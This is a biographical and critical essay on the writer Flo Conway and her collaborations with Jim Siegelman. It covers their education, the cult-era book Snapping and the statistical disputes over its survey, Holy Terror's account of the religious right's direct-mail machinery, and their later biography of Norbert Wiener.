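# Flo Conway: her career and her books with Jim Siegelman

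## Flo Conway's training and her partnership with Jim Siegelman

Flo Conway (born 1941) is an American writer who trained in journalism and communication research. She has published three books, all co-written with Jim Siegelman. *Snapping* (1978) is about sudden personality changes in religious cults and self-help groups. *Holy Terror* (1982) is about the American religious right and its use of television, direct mail and other mass media. *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2005) is a biography of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines.

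Readers interested in the American arguments over cults in the late 1970s tend to know Conway as half of the pair who brought the word "snapping" into use, while historians of computing tend to know her as a biographer of Norbert Wiener. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in his New York Review of Books essay *Norbert Wiener*, counted *Dark Hero* as the third biography of Wiener. The Norbert Wiener Center at the University of Maryland includes it with Wiener's own memoirs in its reading list, *Information on Norbert Wiener*. Conway's education partly explains why two writers on cults spent years on a mathematician.

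### Two educations

The fullest account of Conway's education is an author profile on the website of the American Society for Cybernetics. According to the profile, she took a bachelor's degree in journalism at the University of New Mexico and then a master's degree at the University of Oregon, where she advanced to doctoral candidacy. A doctoral candidate at an American university has normally finished the coursework and qualifying examinations but not the dissertation. The profile lists no dissertation or doctorate, and it gives no dates. Her year of birth and the publication date of *Snapping* suggest that she was a student at some point in the 1960s and 1970s.

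The profile is promotional. It opens by praising the pair's work as groundbreaking and mentions a forthcoming French edition of *Dark Hero* in 2012, so it probably dates from around 2011. It is most likely based on text that Conway and Siegelman supplied. That gives little reason to doubt the degrees, since someone padding a résumé would be unlikely to choose a phrase as modest and exact as "advanced to doctoral candidacy".

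The profile's next claim, that Conway "pioneered the first interdisciplinary program in communication" at Oregon, is less certain. "First" could mean the first at Oregon or the first anywhere. "Pioneered" could mean that she founded the programme or was among its first students, and the second seems more plausible since she was a graduate student at the time. The profile doesn't give the programme's name, a year or the name of a colleague who might confirm the story. The claim is best taken as Conway's own description of her time at Oregon, which may be fair, rather than as established university history.

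Other descriptions of Conway are less detailed or wrong. *Flo Conway*, the author page from her publisher, Hachette Book Group, describes her and Siegelman as "award-winning journalists" and does not mention degrees. *Religious Cults and Government*, the transcript of a February 1979 broadcast of the public television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, labels Conway a "Sociologist". Neither of her degrees was in sociology, and the Society's profile expressly contrasts the pair's approach with sociological and psychological ones.

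Siegelman, ten years younger than Conway, graduated with honours in philosophy from Harvard, according to the same American Society for Cybernetics profile. It says he was president of the *Harvard Lampoon*, the student humour magazine, and then went to Trinity College, Cambridge, on a fellowship for graduate study in philosophy, linguistics and semiotics (the study of signs and how they carry meaning). Some of this has outside support. *Is Your Personality Snapping* (1978), The Harvard Crimson's review of the first book, gives his class as 1973. The review was hostile, so the reviewer had no motive to flatter him. The reference entry *Siegelman, Jim 1951–* lists him on the *Lampoon* staff from 1969 to 1973 and as president in 1971.

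Siegelman's time at Cambridge is harder to date. The *Siegelman, Jim 1951–* entry also lists him as the writer of "The Presspasser", a column syndicated to twenty-six newspapers, in 1972–73, a staff editor and writer at *Playboy* in 1973, a feature writer for the *Detroit News* in 1974, and on the staff of *Harper's Weekly* from 1974 to 1976. A year in England could only just fit into that timetable, unless it came after *Harper's Weekly*. The Society's profile gives no dates for the fellowship and mentions "graduate study" at Cambridge but no degree.

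Conway and Siegelman had both worked in or trained for journalism, then gone on to graduate work on language or communication. Neither had a background in mathematics, and in his New York Review of Books essay Dyson later treated this as the main limit on what they could write about Wiener.

Neither the Society's profile nor Hachette's page describes how Conway and Siegelman met, or who did the interviewing, read the scientific literature or drafted what. The partnership must have begun some time before *Snapping* came out in 1978. Conway's name comes first on the books, and the Texas A&M library catalogue lists her as "main author" of *Snapping* and Siegelman under "other authors", but cataloguers routinely give that position to the first name on a title page. Their educations overlap, so they support only a weak guess that Conway brought the communication theory and Siegelman the philosophy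 and the magazine prose. So the arguments in the books have to count as joint work.

### Communication research, Wiener and feedback

Communication research is the study of how people send, receive and act on messages in conversation, in groups or through the press and broadcasting. It was a young subject when Conway took it up. In *Information as a Construct in Human Communication Systems*, a doctoral thesis in the field, Morris (1968) described a discipline that had appeared only in the previous two decades and whose researchers were still working out its basic concepts. Morris examined one of these concepts, "information", which communication researchers used constantly and had explained in several ways. Mathematicians and engineers, including Wiener, also used the term.

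Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy whose father, a Harvard professor of Slavic languages, schooled him at home. According to The New York Review of Books, he entered Tufts University at eleven, graduated in mathematics at fourteen and had a Harvard doctorate at eighteen. He spent the rest of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he did important work in pure mathematics and liked to talk to engineers and physiologists about their problems.

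One of those problems came from the Second World War. An anti-aircraft shell takes time to reach its target, so the gun must aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Gunners know only the path the aircraft has already flown, and the pilot will be swerving. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow used statistics to look for the prediction most likely to produce a hit, given the past track and the many swerving paths that might follow it. They then tried to build electrical and mechanical equipment that would make this prediction. The army chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories that would be ready sooner, and the Wiener–Bigelow design was never used in combat. The work still contributed to a much more general theory.

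The central idea of that theory is feedback, the use of information about a system's results to correct what it does next. A household thermostat is the standard example. If someone sets it to 20 degrees and the thermometer shows that the room has dropped to 19, a switch turns the heating on. When the thermometer registers that the room has warmed, the switch turns the heating off again. The heating alters the temperature and the temperature controls the heating, so cause and effect run in a circle. The thermostat only has to measure the gap between the actual and desired temperatures and act on it, so it works without forecasting the weather or identifying why the room cooled. If the wire from the thermometer is cut, control is lost because the information no longer arrives. For this reason, Wiener treated communication and control as one subject.

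Wiener thought the same circular process occurred in living things. A person reaching for a glass watches the hand and adjusts its course. In his review *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville (2023) traced Wiener's first statement of the idea to a 1943 paper with Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Wiener had come to the idea partly through regular dinners he held, where scholars from many fields talked about their work. He noticed that they were often describing common mechanisms in different vocabularies. He named the general study cybernetics, from the Greek word for a steersman, who corrects a boat's course by watching where it drifts.

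A conversation has the same structure. A speaker sees a listener frown, concludes that the last sentence failed, and rephrases it. Social scientists saw early on that this idea might be useful to them. Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored a series of meetings on feedback and circular causes. According to the Dubberly Design Office, the participants included the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson as well as Wiener, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician John von Neumann. Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948. He described it as "more or less technical", but it made him famous. In 1950 he published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he wrote for general readers.

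By the time Conway was a graduate student, these ideas had reached communication departments, and some scholars were building on them. In 1974 Klaus Krippendorff organised a conference on communication and control in social processes at what is now the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, and a book came out of it five years later. Krippendorff recalled both in the school's *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (2023). Kincaid (1979), in *The Convergence Model of Communication*, went further and used cybernetics to criticise how the field usually studied communication. Kincaid argued that most earlier research had treated communication as a one-way line from sender to receiver, which biased it towards individual psychology and mechanical explanation. Kincaid instead proposed a cycle in which people exchange information and, over time, move closer together or further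 apart in their understanding.

None of this happened at Oregon. Krippendorff was in Philadelphia, Kincaid was in Honolulu, and Morris's thesis is in the library of Michigan State University. With the work this widely spread, a doctoral candidate in communication anywhere in the country would probably have come across Wiener's ideas, but we can't tell from this what Conway read or who taught her. She could also have picked up the ideas outside a seminar. Rheingold (1985) noted that the language of computing had spread to other fields by then, with biologists speaking of genetic "coding" and psychologists of "reprogramming" old habits. "Deprogramming", the word for an organised and sometimes forcible attempt to make a person give up a group's beliefs, sounds like another example.

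In their American Society for Cybernetics profile, Conway and Siegelman say that their perspective rests on "the new communication sciences" and that Wiener's campaigning for humane uses of technology has shaped every aspect of their collaboration. Hindsight may explain part of this claim, since they had by then finished a biography of Wiener that took eight years. But in January 1982, about fifteen years before they began the biography, they were already using the term "information disease" for the disorder they proposed to explain lasting mental harm in former cult members. Whatever its merits as a diagnosis, the term reflects a view of the mind as something that processes information.

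### Working as a pair

*Snapping* turned Conway and Siegelman into public speakers. According to their American Society for Cybernetics profile, they have appeared on more than 300 radio and television programmes in the United States, Canada and Europe, including "Good Morning America" and "The Tonight Show", and lectured at more than forty colleges and universities, where their books "have long been required texts". The profile doesn't list these appearances and lectures or name any course that required the books. It also mentions articles "by or about them" in *The New York Times*, *People*, *Playboy* and other publications, without separating what they wrote from what others wrote about them. They certainly wrote two of the magazine pieces, one in *Playboy* in 1979 and one in *Science Digest* in January 1982 that reported their questionnaire study of former cult members.

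According to the profile, Conway and Siegelman testified in 1979 at "joint U. S. House-Senate hearings" on cults. Robert Dole, a Republican senator from Kansas, called the meeting for 5 February 1979, less than three months after more than 900 members of the People's Temple died at Jonestown in Guyana, where attackers also killed the visiting congressman Leo Ryan. A press release in the Dole Archives (1979) announced that thirteen witnesses, including "authors", would appear in the Senate Caucus Room. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that evening, Jim Lehrer said it had technically not been a hearing, and Dole described it as an informal information session that he had called with another senator and four members of the House. In a clip shown on the programme, Conway told the room that the issue was one of mental health, not of religion or personal belief.

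The profile describes the event correctly but slightly overstates its official standing. The slip is understandable, since Dole's own office had used the word "hearing", but it is a reasonable guide to reading entries that are harder to check, such as the awards. The profile lists recognition from the National Mental Health Association and the International Communication Association, a scholarly society in Conway's field, but does not identify the writings that earned it. It gives more detail about the Leo J. Ryan Award, named after the murdered congressman, which the pair received in March 2000.

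They also became publishers. Lippincott published *Snapping* in 1978, and a paperback followed a year later. The second edition came out in 1995 from Stillpoint Press, a New York company whose officers were Conway and Siegelman. Authors often reissue a book themselves once the original publisher has lost interest, but this meant that no outside publisher had to be convinced that the book's claims were still worth printing after seventeen years and considerable academic debate. They returned to a commercial publisher, Basic Books, for *Dark Hero*.

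## Snapping (1978) and the dispute over its evidence

*Snapping: America's Epidemic of Sudden Personality Change* tries to explain a change that many American parents described in their children in the 1970s. A son or daughter went to a weekend workshop, stayed on, dropped out of college and afterwards seemed like somebody else. "That's not my kid anymore" was a typical remark, according to *Changes in the North American Cult Awareness Movement* (2013), a history by long-standing members of the movement these families started. Conway and Siegelman thought the changes were real and sudden, and that certain groups caused them by affecting how a person handles information.

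The book covers much more than religious communes. The Harvard Crimson's reviewer listed the Unification Church (whose members the press called Moonies), Hare Krishna, Scientology, the Children of God and the Love Family, along with born-again Christianity, Transcendental Meditation and est, a commercial self-improvement course. Conway and Siegelman also discussed the Manson murders and Patty Hearst, the newspaper heiress who joined the political group that had kidnapped her. They therefore needed a single mechanism that could explain both people who gave up their homes and people who paid for a course and went back to work.

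### From overload to snapping

In Conway and Siegelman's account, the process starts when the group takes the recruit to an unfamiliar place away from family and friends. Recruits eat less protein and sleep little. Organisers keep emotions high and fill the day with scripted, childlike activities. Recruits hear a constant stream of radical ideas, with no time to think them over and no way to check them against anything outside the group.

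Conway and Siegelman regarded making sense of things as a basic drive of the nervous system. In their account, the recruit's mind keeps trying to make sense of all this until it can't keep up. The recruit then escapes the crisis by accepting the whole new system of belief at once. They called this moment snapping, "an unforeseen break in the continuity of awareness".

Conway and Siegelman used "snapping" for an event and proposed "information disease" as the name for the lasting condition that could follow it. They described its symptoms as "bizarre disturbances of awareness, perception, memory" and other basic capacities for processing information. They thought hours of daily chanting, meditation or speaking in tongues kept members from thinking critically and eventually altered pathways in the brain. *Deprogramming: A Case Study* (1989) groups *Snapping* with other works that linked life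 in cults to hypnotic or trance-like states.

Older theories of brainwashing relied on captivity. Richardson explained in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that their supporters traced the techniques to the Soviet purge trials of the 1930s and to Chinese treatment of prisoners during the Korean War. He saw obvious problems in applying such theories where nobody uses physical force. Conway and Siegelman had a partial answer, since in their theory the pressure comes through communication and doesn't require captivity. But this also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any intense retreat or training course involves tiredness, strong feeling and new ideas, whereas captivity is easy to identify.

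The theory's vocabulary comes from the communication sciences. In cybernetic terms, an isolated recruit has lost feedback, like a thermostat with a cut wire. "Overload" recalls the information theory Claude Shannon published in 1948, which holds that every channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry messages reliably. Catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics fashionable in the 1970s, describes how a smooth increase in pressure can produce a sudden jump, as snapping is supposed to do. These comparisons make the theory easier to picture, but they aren't evidence for it. Applying Shannon's mathematics to a recruit would require measuring how much information the person received and how much he or she could handle, and interviews can't provide either measurement.

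Conway and Siegelman's evidence in 1978 consisted largely of interviews with former members, deprogrammers and neuroscientists. The Crimson's reviewer complained that the former members had all gone through deprogramming, and that Conway and Siegelman never suggested that some converts might be happier than before.

### Deprogramming as cure and as evidence

Conway and Siegelman believed that people could leave a group as suddenly as they had joined it, and used the word "snapping" for both. If isolation and overload had stopped a member from questioning the group's ideas, a deprogrammer could restart the questioning by supplying the missing information and demanding answers. In practice, deprogramming meant long hours of talk about the group, often in a room the member wasn't free to leave.

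Conway and Siegelman interviewed Ted Patrick, the best-known deprogrammer. Parents were turning to Patrick by 1971, according to *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017). Kent and Swanson estimate that Patrick and others carried out at least many hundreds of deprogrammings, and almost certainly thousands. Some were violent and others involved little coercion. When Patrick succeeded, he tried to get the former member to sign a statement denouncing the group and, if possible, repeat the denunciation at a press conference.

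Kent and Swanson describe the case of Linda Epstein, a nineteen-year-old Hare Krishna devotee. In Toronto in 1975, after three nights with Patrick and his associates, she signed a prepared statement that included the claim that she would have killed her parents if the group's leaders had ordered it. She rejoined the group that December, and later said that she had signed under duress and that the statement didn't reflect her feelings. Kent and Swanson warn against treating every such statement as false because of her case. That seems right, but her case does show why a researcher can't simply take a new defector's story as an independent report of life inside the group.

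The families' movement treated such stories as proof. *Changes in the North American Cult Awareness Movement* describes the reasoning as circular: cults brainwash young people, deprogramming frees them, the freed members are grateful, and so brainwashing must be why they joined. Deprogramming also failed fairly often. Martin, Langone and colleagues (1992) cite a survey of parents in which 37 per cent of attempts ended with the son or daughter going back to the group. Of those who went back, a quarter later left on their own.

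### The Conway and Siegelman survey

Conway and Siegelman then tried to quantify their theory with a questionnaire for former cult members. They published the results in *Science Digest* in January 1982 as "Information Disease: Have the Cults Created a New Mental Illness?" The respondents came through the network of parents' organisations and former members that opposed cults. Langone (2005), a psychologist who worked with one of the main anti-cult organisations, calls this a snowball sample, in which participants refer researchers to people they know.

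Langone reports 426 respondents from 48 groups. Other accounts of the 1982 article give 400, and a fuller analysis in 1986 used 353. The sample was less varied than it looks from the number of groups, since the Unification Church alone supplied 44 per cent of respondents and five groups together supplied 76 per cent. About 70 per cent of respondents had been deprogrammed. On average they had joined at 21 and stayed for 2.7 years.

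The questionnaire covered daily life in the group, how the person had left, the symptoms that followed and how long recovery took. Respondents reported spending between three and seven hours a day on chanting, meditation or similar practices. Lectures and other rituals brought the average to 55 hours a week. About 20 per cent reported physical punishment, such as beatings or the withholding of food. Roughly half reported "floating", in which a person slips back without warning into the trance-like state of the group's rituals.

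Conway and Siegelman's three main conclusions were that psychological harm increased with the time a member had spent in ritual and indoctrination, that most of the damage happened in the first few months, and that deprogramming helped. Former members who had been deprogrammed reported taking an average of 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the others, and reported fewer than half as many long-term effects.

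The link with ritual was much weaker in the 1986 analysis, which Conway and Siegelman wrote with two colleagues. Time in ritual had a correlation of 0.21 with depression, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.15 for disorientation and 0.12 for sexual problems. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so time in ritual accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences in depression and less for the other two. Even with an unbiased sample, the time someone had spent chanting would be a poor predictor of how depressed they were.

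Some symptom rates also changed between the two reports. The rate for suicidal or self-destructive tendencies was 21 per cent in 1982, but Martin and colleagues give 52 per cent from the 1986 paper. The smaller sample is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Their list omits floating, which was at exactly 52 per cent in 1982, so someone may have copied a number onto the wrong line. Martin and colleagues also point out that the questionnaire asked about "lasting effects", so some answers may describe troubles that began inside the group.

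### The argument over the statistics

The social psychologist Brock Kilbourne was the survey's first detailed critic in the *Journal for the Scientific Study of Religion*. Kilbourne (1983), in *The Conway and Siegelman claims against religious cults*, reanalysed the published figures and found no support for Conway and Siegelman's conclusions. Some of the relationships ran the other way, which Kilbourne took as a sign that membership might have benefits.

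Two years later Maher and Langone (1985), in *Kilbourne on Conway and Siegelman*, replied that Kilbourne's statistics were flawed and supported no conclusion in either direction. They conceded that Conway and Siegelman had published little statistical analysis. Their defence was narrow, considering that Langone belonged to the movement the survey had drawn on. Kilbourne stood by the original findings in *A reply to Maher and Langone's statistical critique of Kilbourne* (1986).

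Lee Kirkpatrick reanalysed the data in the same journal in 1988. He identified several errors in Kilbourne's work, including unsuitable measures of correlation, and got results that pointed towards harm when he used more suitable ones. That badly damaged Kilbourne's case. Kirkpatrick's recalculation could correct the relationship between ritual and symptoms among the people who answered, but it couldn't make them representative of everyone who had ever joined a cult. It therefore can't show that cults do more harm than Conway and Siegelman had claimed, although some later summaries say it did.

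### Who answered the questionnaire

In *The cult withdrawal syndrome*, Lewis and Bromley (1987) objected that most of the respondents had gone through deprogramming, that some were in therapy and that hostility to cults ran through the research. They then asked 154 former members about seven of the symptoms from the 1982 article. Of these members, 89 had left on their own, 29 had left after voluntary counselling and 36 had gone through deprogramming.

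| Symptom | Conway and Siegelman, 1982 | Lewis and Bromley, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Floating or altered states | 52% | 28.6% |
| Nightmares | 40% | 25.3% |
| Unable to stop mental rhythms of chanting | 35% | 25.3% |
| Memory loss | 21% | 26.0% |
| Suicidal or self-destructive tendencies | 21% | 18.8% |
| Hallucinations or delusions | 14% | 15.6% |
| Violent outbursts | 14% | 20.8% |

The overall rates differ less than one might expect, and three of the seven are higher in Lewis and Bromley's survey. Symptoms varied greatly with how people had left, but had little to do with how long they had been members. Only 27 per cent of those who walked away reported any of the symptoms, compared with 76 per cent after voluntary counselling and 89 per cent after deprogramming.

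A hypothetical example shows how a sample with many deprogrammed people could mislead. Suppose a group has 1,000 former members, of whom 900 walked away and 100 were deprogrammed, and that membership itself does no harm. Ten per cent of young people have frequent nightmares anyway, but deprogramming is so frightening that it raises the rate to 60 per cent. Then 90 of those who walked away and 60 of those who were deprogrammed have frequent nightmares, which is 15 per cent of all former members.

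Suppose a researcher finds 100 of them through a parents' organisation, and 70 have gone through deprogramming. The researcher should expect 42 people with nightmares among those 70 and three among the other 30, or 45 per cent altogether. Compared with 10 per cent among other young people, this looks like serious damage from the group, although in this example the group caused none of the nightmares.

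The real figures don't prove that this happened. Parents may have been most likely to hire a deprogrammer when their child was already doing badly, and the same pattern would then appear even if deprogramming did no harm. Lewis and Bromley also used a type of correlation designed for numerical scales, but their three ways of leaving were categories. This affects their formal test more than the simple contrast between 27 and 89 per cent.

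Deprogrammed people did better than other former members in one survey and worse in the other, most likely because the surveys reached different groups of people who had left on their own. Someone who had left without help and was doing well had little reason to contact an organisation for worried families, so Conway and Siegelman probably heard from those who were struggling. Deprogrammed people would look healthy by comparison.

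A later survey by Langone and colleagues makes it harder to attribute all the distress to deprogramming. They used a similar snowball method and reached 308 people from 101 groups. Only 13 per cent had been deprogrammed and 60 per cent had left without any intervention, yet 67 per cent reported depression and 55 per cent reported floating. But these respondents also came through the cult-critical network, and 70 per cent had received counselling after leaving. The sociologist Trudy Solomon had suggested in 1981 that contact with the network influenced how former members saw their past. Martin and colleagues replied that people who felt warmly about their old group would probably stay away from the network, and that its members might help others recognise real harm. Surveys of the network alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

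In a better study, researchers would give standard psychological tests to everyone at a group's first workshop, before anyone joined. They would repeat the tests at fixed intervals, whether people went home, stayed, walked away or left through deprogramming, and compare the members with similar people who never joined. Such a study would need the group's cooperation, which introduces its own bias. Langone (1993), in *Research on Destructive Cults*, noted that one study at a meeting organised by the Unification Church had a response rate of 100 per cent, while another team posted 100 questionnaires to members of various groups and got no replies.

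The same problem affects research that went against Conway and Siegelman's claims. Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979), in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, interviewed and tested 50 current and former members and found no mental illness in the legal sense. But Ungerleider and Wellisch had offered to present their findings in court if asked. Many current members took part for that reason, so those members had a strong motive to appear mentally healthy.

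### How the theory has fared

Later research has supported Conway and Siegelman's concern for former members better than their explanation. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 66 people who had left the Unification Church an average of 3.8 years earlier. Their general well-being was about the same as that of a comparison group who had never belonged, but 36 per cent said that serious emotional problems had appeared after they left, and 3 per cent had been hospitalised for them. In another study, of 45 people who had left three groups voluntarily, 40 per cent described some difficulty in the first year, but 89 per cent said they had settled back into ordinary life within two years. These findings suggest that a substantial minority of former members suffer, but that most recover without a deprogrammer.

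Conway and Siegelman's "information disease" did not become an established diagnosis. Clinicians who treated distressed former members generally used existing categories, such as post-traumatic stress and dissociative disorders. By the early 2000s nobody had shown that the syndrome was distinct from other conditions or specific to cults.

Cult critics also moved away from a single model of recruitment. In his 2005 article, Langone recalled complaining about the "Moonification" of the subject, because the Unification Church's training centre at Booneville, California, had become the pattern for every cult. The centre used unusually systematic methods, and its former members filled the early parents' groups. The critics' views became more varied as more people arrived who had walked away from other kinds of group. The sudden conversion described in *Snapping* may fit some young people at Booneville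 reasonably well but be a poor guide to someone who drifted into a small Bible group over several years.

Sociologists have not settled the wider dispute over brainwashing. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing*, found that participants hadn't made clear whether the word meant a psychological condition or a programme that a group carries out. The same ambiguity affects snapping, since a group could use manipulative methods that leave many recruits unchanged, and a person could change suddenly without such methods. *The Brainwashing Myth*, on the website Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple, rejects brainwashing as an explanation even for Jonestown, where its author lost two sisters and a nephew.

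Some of the sociologists who criticised brainwashing theories went too far in the other direction. Kent and Swanson show that several prominent scholars came to dismiss former members' accounts altogether. Lewis called such accounts untrustworthy in 1989, two years after publishing a survey that depended on former members' answers. In two court cases they examined, Kent and Swanson found that most of the former members' information was credible and that current members often lied. It is sensible to check the accounts of both sides, which Conway and Siegelman didn't do in *Snapping*.

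### Congress, a second edition and an award

Conway and Siegelman spoke at Senator Dole's meeting on cults in February 1979, when these arguments had barely begun. Conway said there that the issue was mental health rather than religion, a distinction that mattered legally because the American constitution protects religious belief. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, called this framing "medicalized". If a convert has lost the capacity to decide, interfering with the conversion no longer looks like an attack on religious freedom. At the time, activists were seeking laws that would have let parents have an adult child examined by mental health professionals, even against the group's wishes.

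*Snapping*'s influence on that campaign is hard to judge, since the deaths at Jonestown would have brought cults to Washington's attention without any book. Conway and Siegelman did supply a memorable word and at least one figure that others could use. Rudin's law-review article *Cult Phenomenon* cited their estimate that three million Americans were or had been in cults, alongside a similar figure from the psychologist Margaret Singer.

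Critics had been faulting the survey for a dozen years by the time the second edition of *Snapping* came out in 1995. *Library Journal* still recommended the book to public and academic libraries. Conway and Siegelman received the Leo J. Ryan Award in 2000. Their American Society for Cybernetics profile quotes the citation, which praised their courage and perseverance in "the battle against tyranny over the mind of man".

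## Holy Terror (1982) and the turn to Norbert Wiener

In *Holy Terror*, published by Doubleday in June 1982, Conway and Siegelman wrote about the American religious right, a loose alliance of fundamentalist preachers, anti-abortion campaigners and conservative organisers that had become a force in national politics by the 1980 elections. The movement used television and the post to influence people, most of whom it never met. *Snapping* had mostly been about groups that took recruits away from home and worked on them face to face.

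### The argument of the book

Conway and Siegelman thought the religious right drew its strength from combining several kinds of communication. Their American Society for Cybernetics profile lists satellite and cable television, computerised direct mail and networks of local organisers. Television took a preacher into homes far from his church. Letters sent to computerised lists of likely supporters raised money and showed who was willing to give. Local groups could then get sympathisers to meetings and polling stations. The pair thought the movement was using these methods to change people's beliefs and values as well as their votes.

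Conway and Siegelman gathered much of their evidence by interviewing people around the country. In its synopsis of a reissue, the bookseller Blackwell's (2024) promises "people on all sides of the issues", but the examples it gives are politicians the movement had tried to unseat, born-again Christians who disliked its politics, and people who had suffered mentally in fundamentalist churches or organisations. All of them had reason to oppose the movement. *Snapping* had the same weakness. In *Holy Terror*, it matters less for the account of mailing lists and broadcasts, which other people could check, than for claims about what the messages did to people's minds.

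In *Holy Terror*, according to Kirkus Reviews (1982), Conway and Siegelman also explained the Christian right's propaganda through "models" taken from Hitler, Lenin and Mao, and warned of a broader "spiritual imperialism" that included fundamentalists around the world. Their examples ranged from Agudat Israel, an Orthodox Jewish party, to the Afrikaner Resistance Movement in South Africa. These groups did not share a religion or an organisation, so comparing them does little to explain how any one of them won support.

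### Richard Viguerie's mailing list

One of the book's main targets was the computerised mailing list of Richard Viguerie, a fundraiser in the Washington area. An essay in The New York Review of Books in November 1981 had already described his business in some detail, with figures that show how the system worked.

Viguerie began in the early 1960s by raising money for a conservative youth organisation. He disliked asking in person, so he wrote letters. In 1964 he set up his own company and started compiling a master list of American conservatives. For each campaign the company had to find or buy suitable names, write a letter, test it, post it in bulk and record who gave. A mailing could often break even if 1 or 2 per cent of recipients replied, but even that was hard to achieve.

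Breaking even on a first mailing was good enough because the profit came from writing again to the people who had given. In an invented example, a campaign sends 100,000 letters at 30 cents each, or $30,000 in all. If 1.5 per cent of recipients send $20, the campaign breaks even and has the names of 1,500 people who give to this sort of cause. Writing to them again costs $450, and if one in five sends another $20, the second mailing brings in $6,000.

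Clients didn't always receive that profit. Viguerie raised $2.3 million for Citizens for Decent Literature in 1971 and 1972, and 81 per cent of it went back to his company in costs and fees. In 1976 the Bibles for Asia Society reported that he had raised $808,028 at a cost of $889,225, so money that donors thought was buying Bibles had paid for postage. This is a good example of the breakdown of ethics in communication that Conway and Siegelman warned about, and it can be explained without a theory of mind control.

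In Wiener's terms, direct mail gave the movement feedback. A broadcaster learns little about who is watching, but a direct mailer can use each reply to improve the next letter. By 1980 Viguerie had the names of 4.5 million conservative contributors. He could write to members of the National Rifle Association on behalf of a congressional candidate, then use the donors' names to raise money for another conservative group. He was making the new coalition, in the essay's words, "inside the computers", without waiting for the leaders of different interest groups to agree.

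A change in the law helped him. From 1974 nobody could give more than $1,000 to any one candidate, which made large numbers of small donors more valuable. The law put no such limit on gifts to political action committees, which raise money and spend it on elections. Four of these committees, all clients of Viguerie, raised $18.5 million between them in 1979 and 1980.

Around 1977 or 1978, two of Viguerie's associates, Paul Weyrich and Howard Phillips, decided that social issues could win over conservative Democrats. Two organisers with church connections introduced them to television preachers, including Jerry Falwell, a Baptist minister in Virginia who had a programme called the "Old Time Gospel Hour". One result was the Moral Majority, which Falwell fronted. Weyrich and Phillips then spent two years acquainting each group with the others' causes. Falwell at first ignored *Roe v. Wade*,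 the 1973 Supreme Court decision that legalised abortion, but later put abortion at the top of his list of evils. According to Facing South's *The Appeal of the New Right* (1984), a dozen other groups on the right were by then also using direct mail, television or both to win support.

This history supports Conway and Siegelman on the machinery, but gives less support to the idea that it could remake the beliefs of a whole population. When a mailing breaks even, 98 or 99 per cent of recipients have sent no money, and those who did were mostly on the list because they already sympathised with the cause. Viguerie also backed John Ashbrook for the Republican presidential nomination in 1972, lost a quarter of a million dollars of his own money and failed to win a single delegate. Direct mail seems to have been better at finding conservatives than at creating them. The organisers did get many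 normally apolitical people to vote, and The New York Review of Books essay acknowledged that this may have decided some races in 1980, but it couldn't quantify the effect.

### The reviews, and the claim to be first

Kirkus Reviews was unsympathetic to the religious right but still found *Holy Terror* "overwrought and underedited". Its reviewer thought Conway and Siegelman knew their communication science but were naive about history and sociology, and did not understand where the movement came from. (The review also gave Conway a Ph.D., which her own profile doesn't claim.) The reviewer added that readers who could ignore the rhetoric would find the book "a repository of information" about figures such as Weyrich and about political action committees. That assessment seems fair, since the information was easier to establish than the conspiracy the book alleged. Kirkus later called Perry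 Deane Young's *God's Bullies*, on the same subject, "no more distinguished" than earlier exposés and gave *Holy Terror* as its example.

Evangelicals were angrier. Christianity Today's *Faith according to Fiction* (1984) placed *Holy Terror* among dozens of popular attacks on the religious right that "rank with the best of red scare propaganda". The article was mainly about novels and didn't address any specific claim in the book. Two historians it quoted made better objections to the whole genre. Timothy Smith said it left out most evangelicals, who came from several quite different traditions. George Marsden thought the left took the right's sermons too literally, because revivalist preachers had always talked dramatically. His point has some force against a book whose subtitle begins "The Fundamentalist War on America's Freedoms". But Weyrich, who was not a preacher, had also called the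 struggle a war and said it needed the same intensity as a shooting war.

Conway and Siegelman's American Society for Cybernetics profile calls them "the first to expose the messages and machinery" of the religious right, at a time when the movement "was still in its infancy". As stated, the claim is wrong. The New York Review of Books essay came out seven months before *Holy Terror* and covered the mailing list, the committees, the television preachers and how the organisers had brought them together. It took some of its figures on Viguerie from an earlier book, Alan Crawford's *Thunder on the Right*. It was also partly a review of a book by Viguerie, who had described the movement's structure and methods because he was proud of them. The movement was not very young by 1982, either. Soon after the 1980 election, ABC's "Nightline" had put Falwell and Weyrich on air with three Democratic senators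 who had just lost their seats.

Conway and Siegelman may have been working on the book before the essay appeared, and they may have been the first to treat the subject at length as a problem in communication, which would be a reasonable claim. But the publicity for the reissue, which their own Stillpoint Press published in November 2024 with a new preface, repeats the broader claim, calling them "the first investigative journalists to expose" the movement.

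### Why Wiener

Conway and Siegelman's next new book, published twenty-three years after *Holy Terror*, was about the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who died in 1964. In their American Society for Cybernetics profile, they describe it as a return to "the scientific foundations of their work". They also acknowledge a moral debt to Wiener's campaign for "the human use of human beings", his phrase for technology that serves people.

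*Holy Terror* makes the moral debt easier to believe than *Snapping* does. Wiener worried about what powerful people would do with a science of control. Glanville noted that Wiener had seen Europe's fascists pervert the idea of control, and that he came to regret the momentum of the purely technical side of cybernetics. Conway and Siegelman had compared television preachers with Hitler's propagandists, so they would have found Wiener's fears familiar. This doesn't prove that they had Wiener in mind in 1982, but it makes their choice of him as a subject less odd than it looks from a list of their titles.

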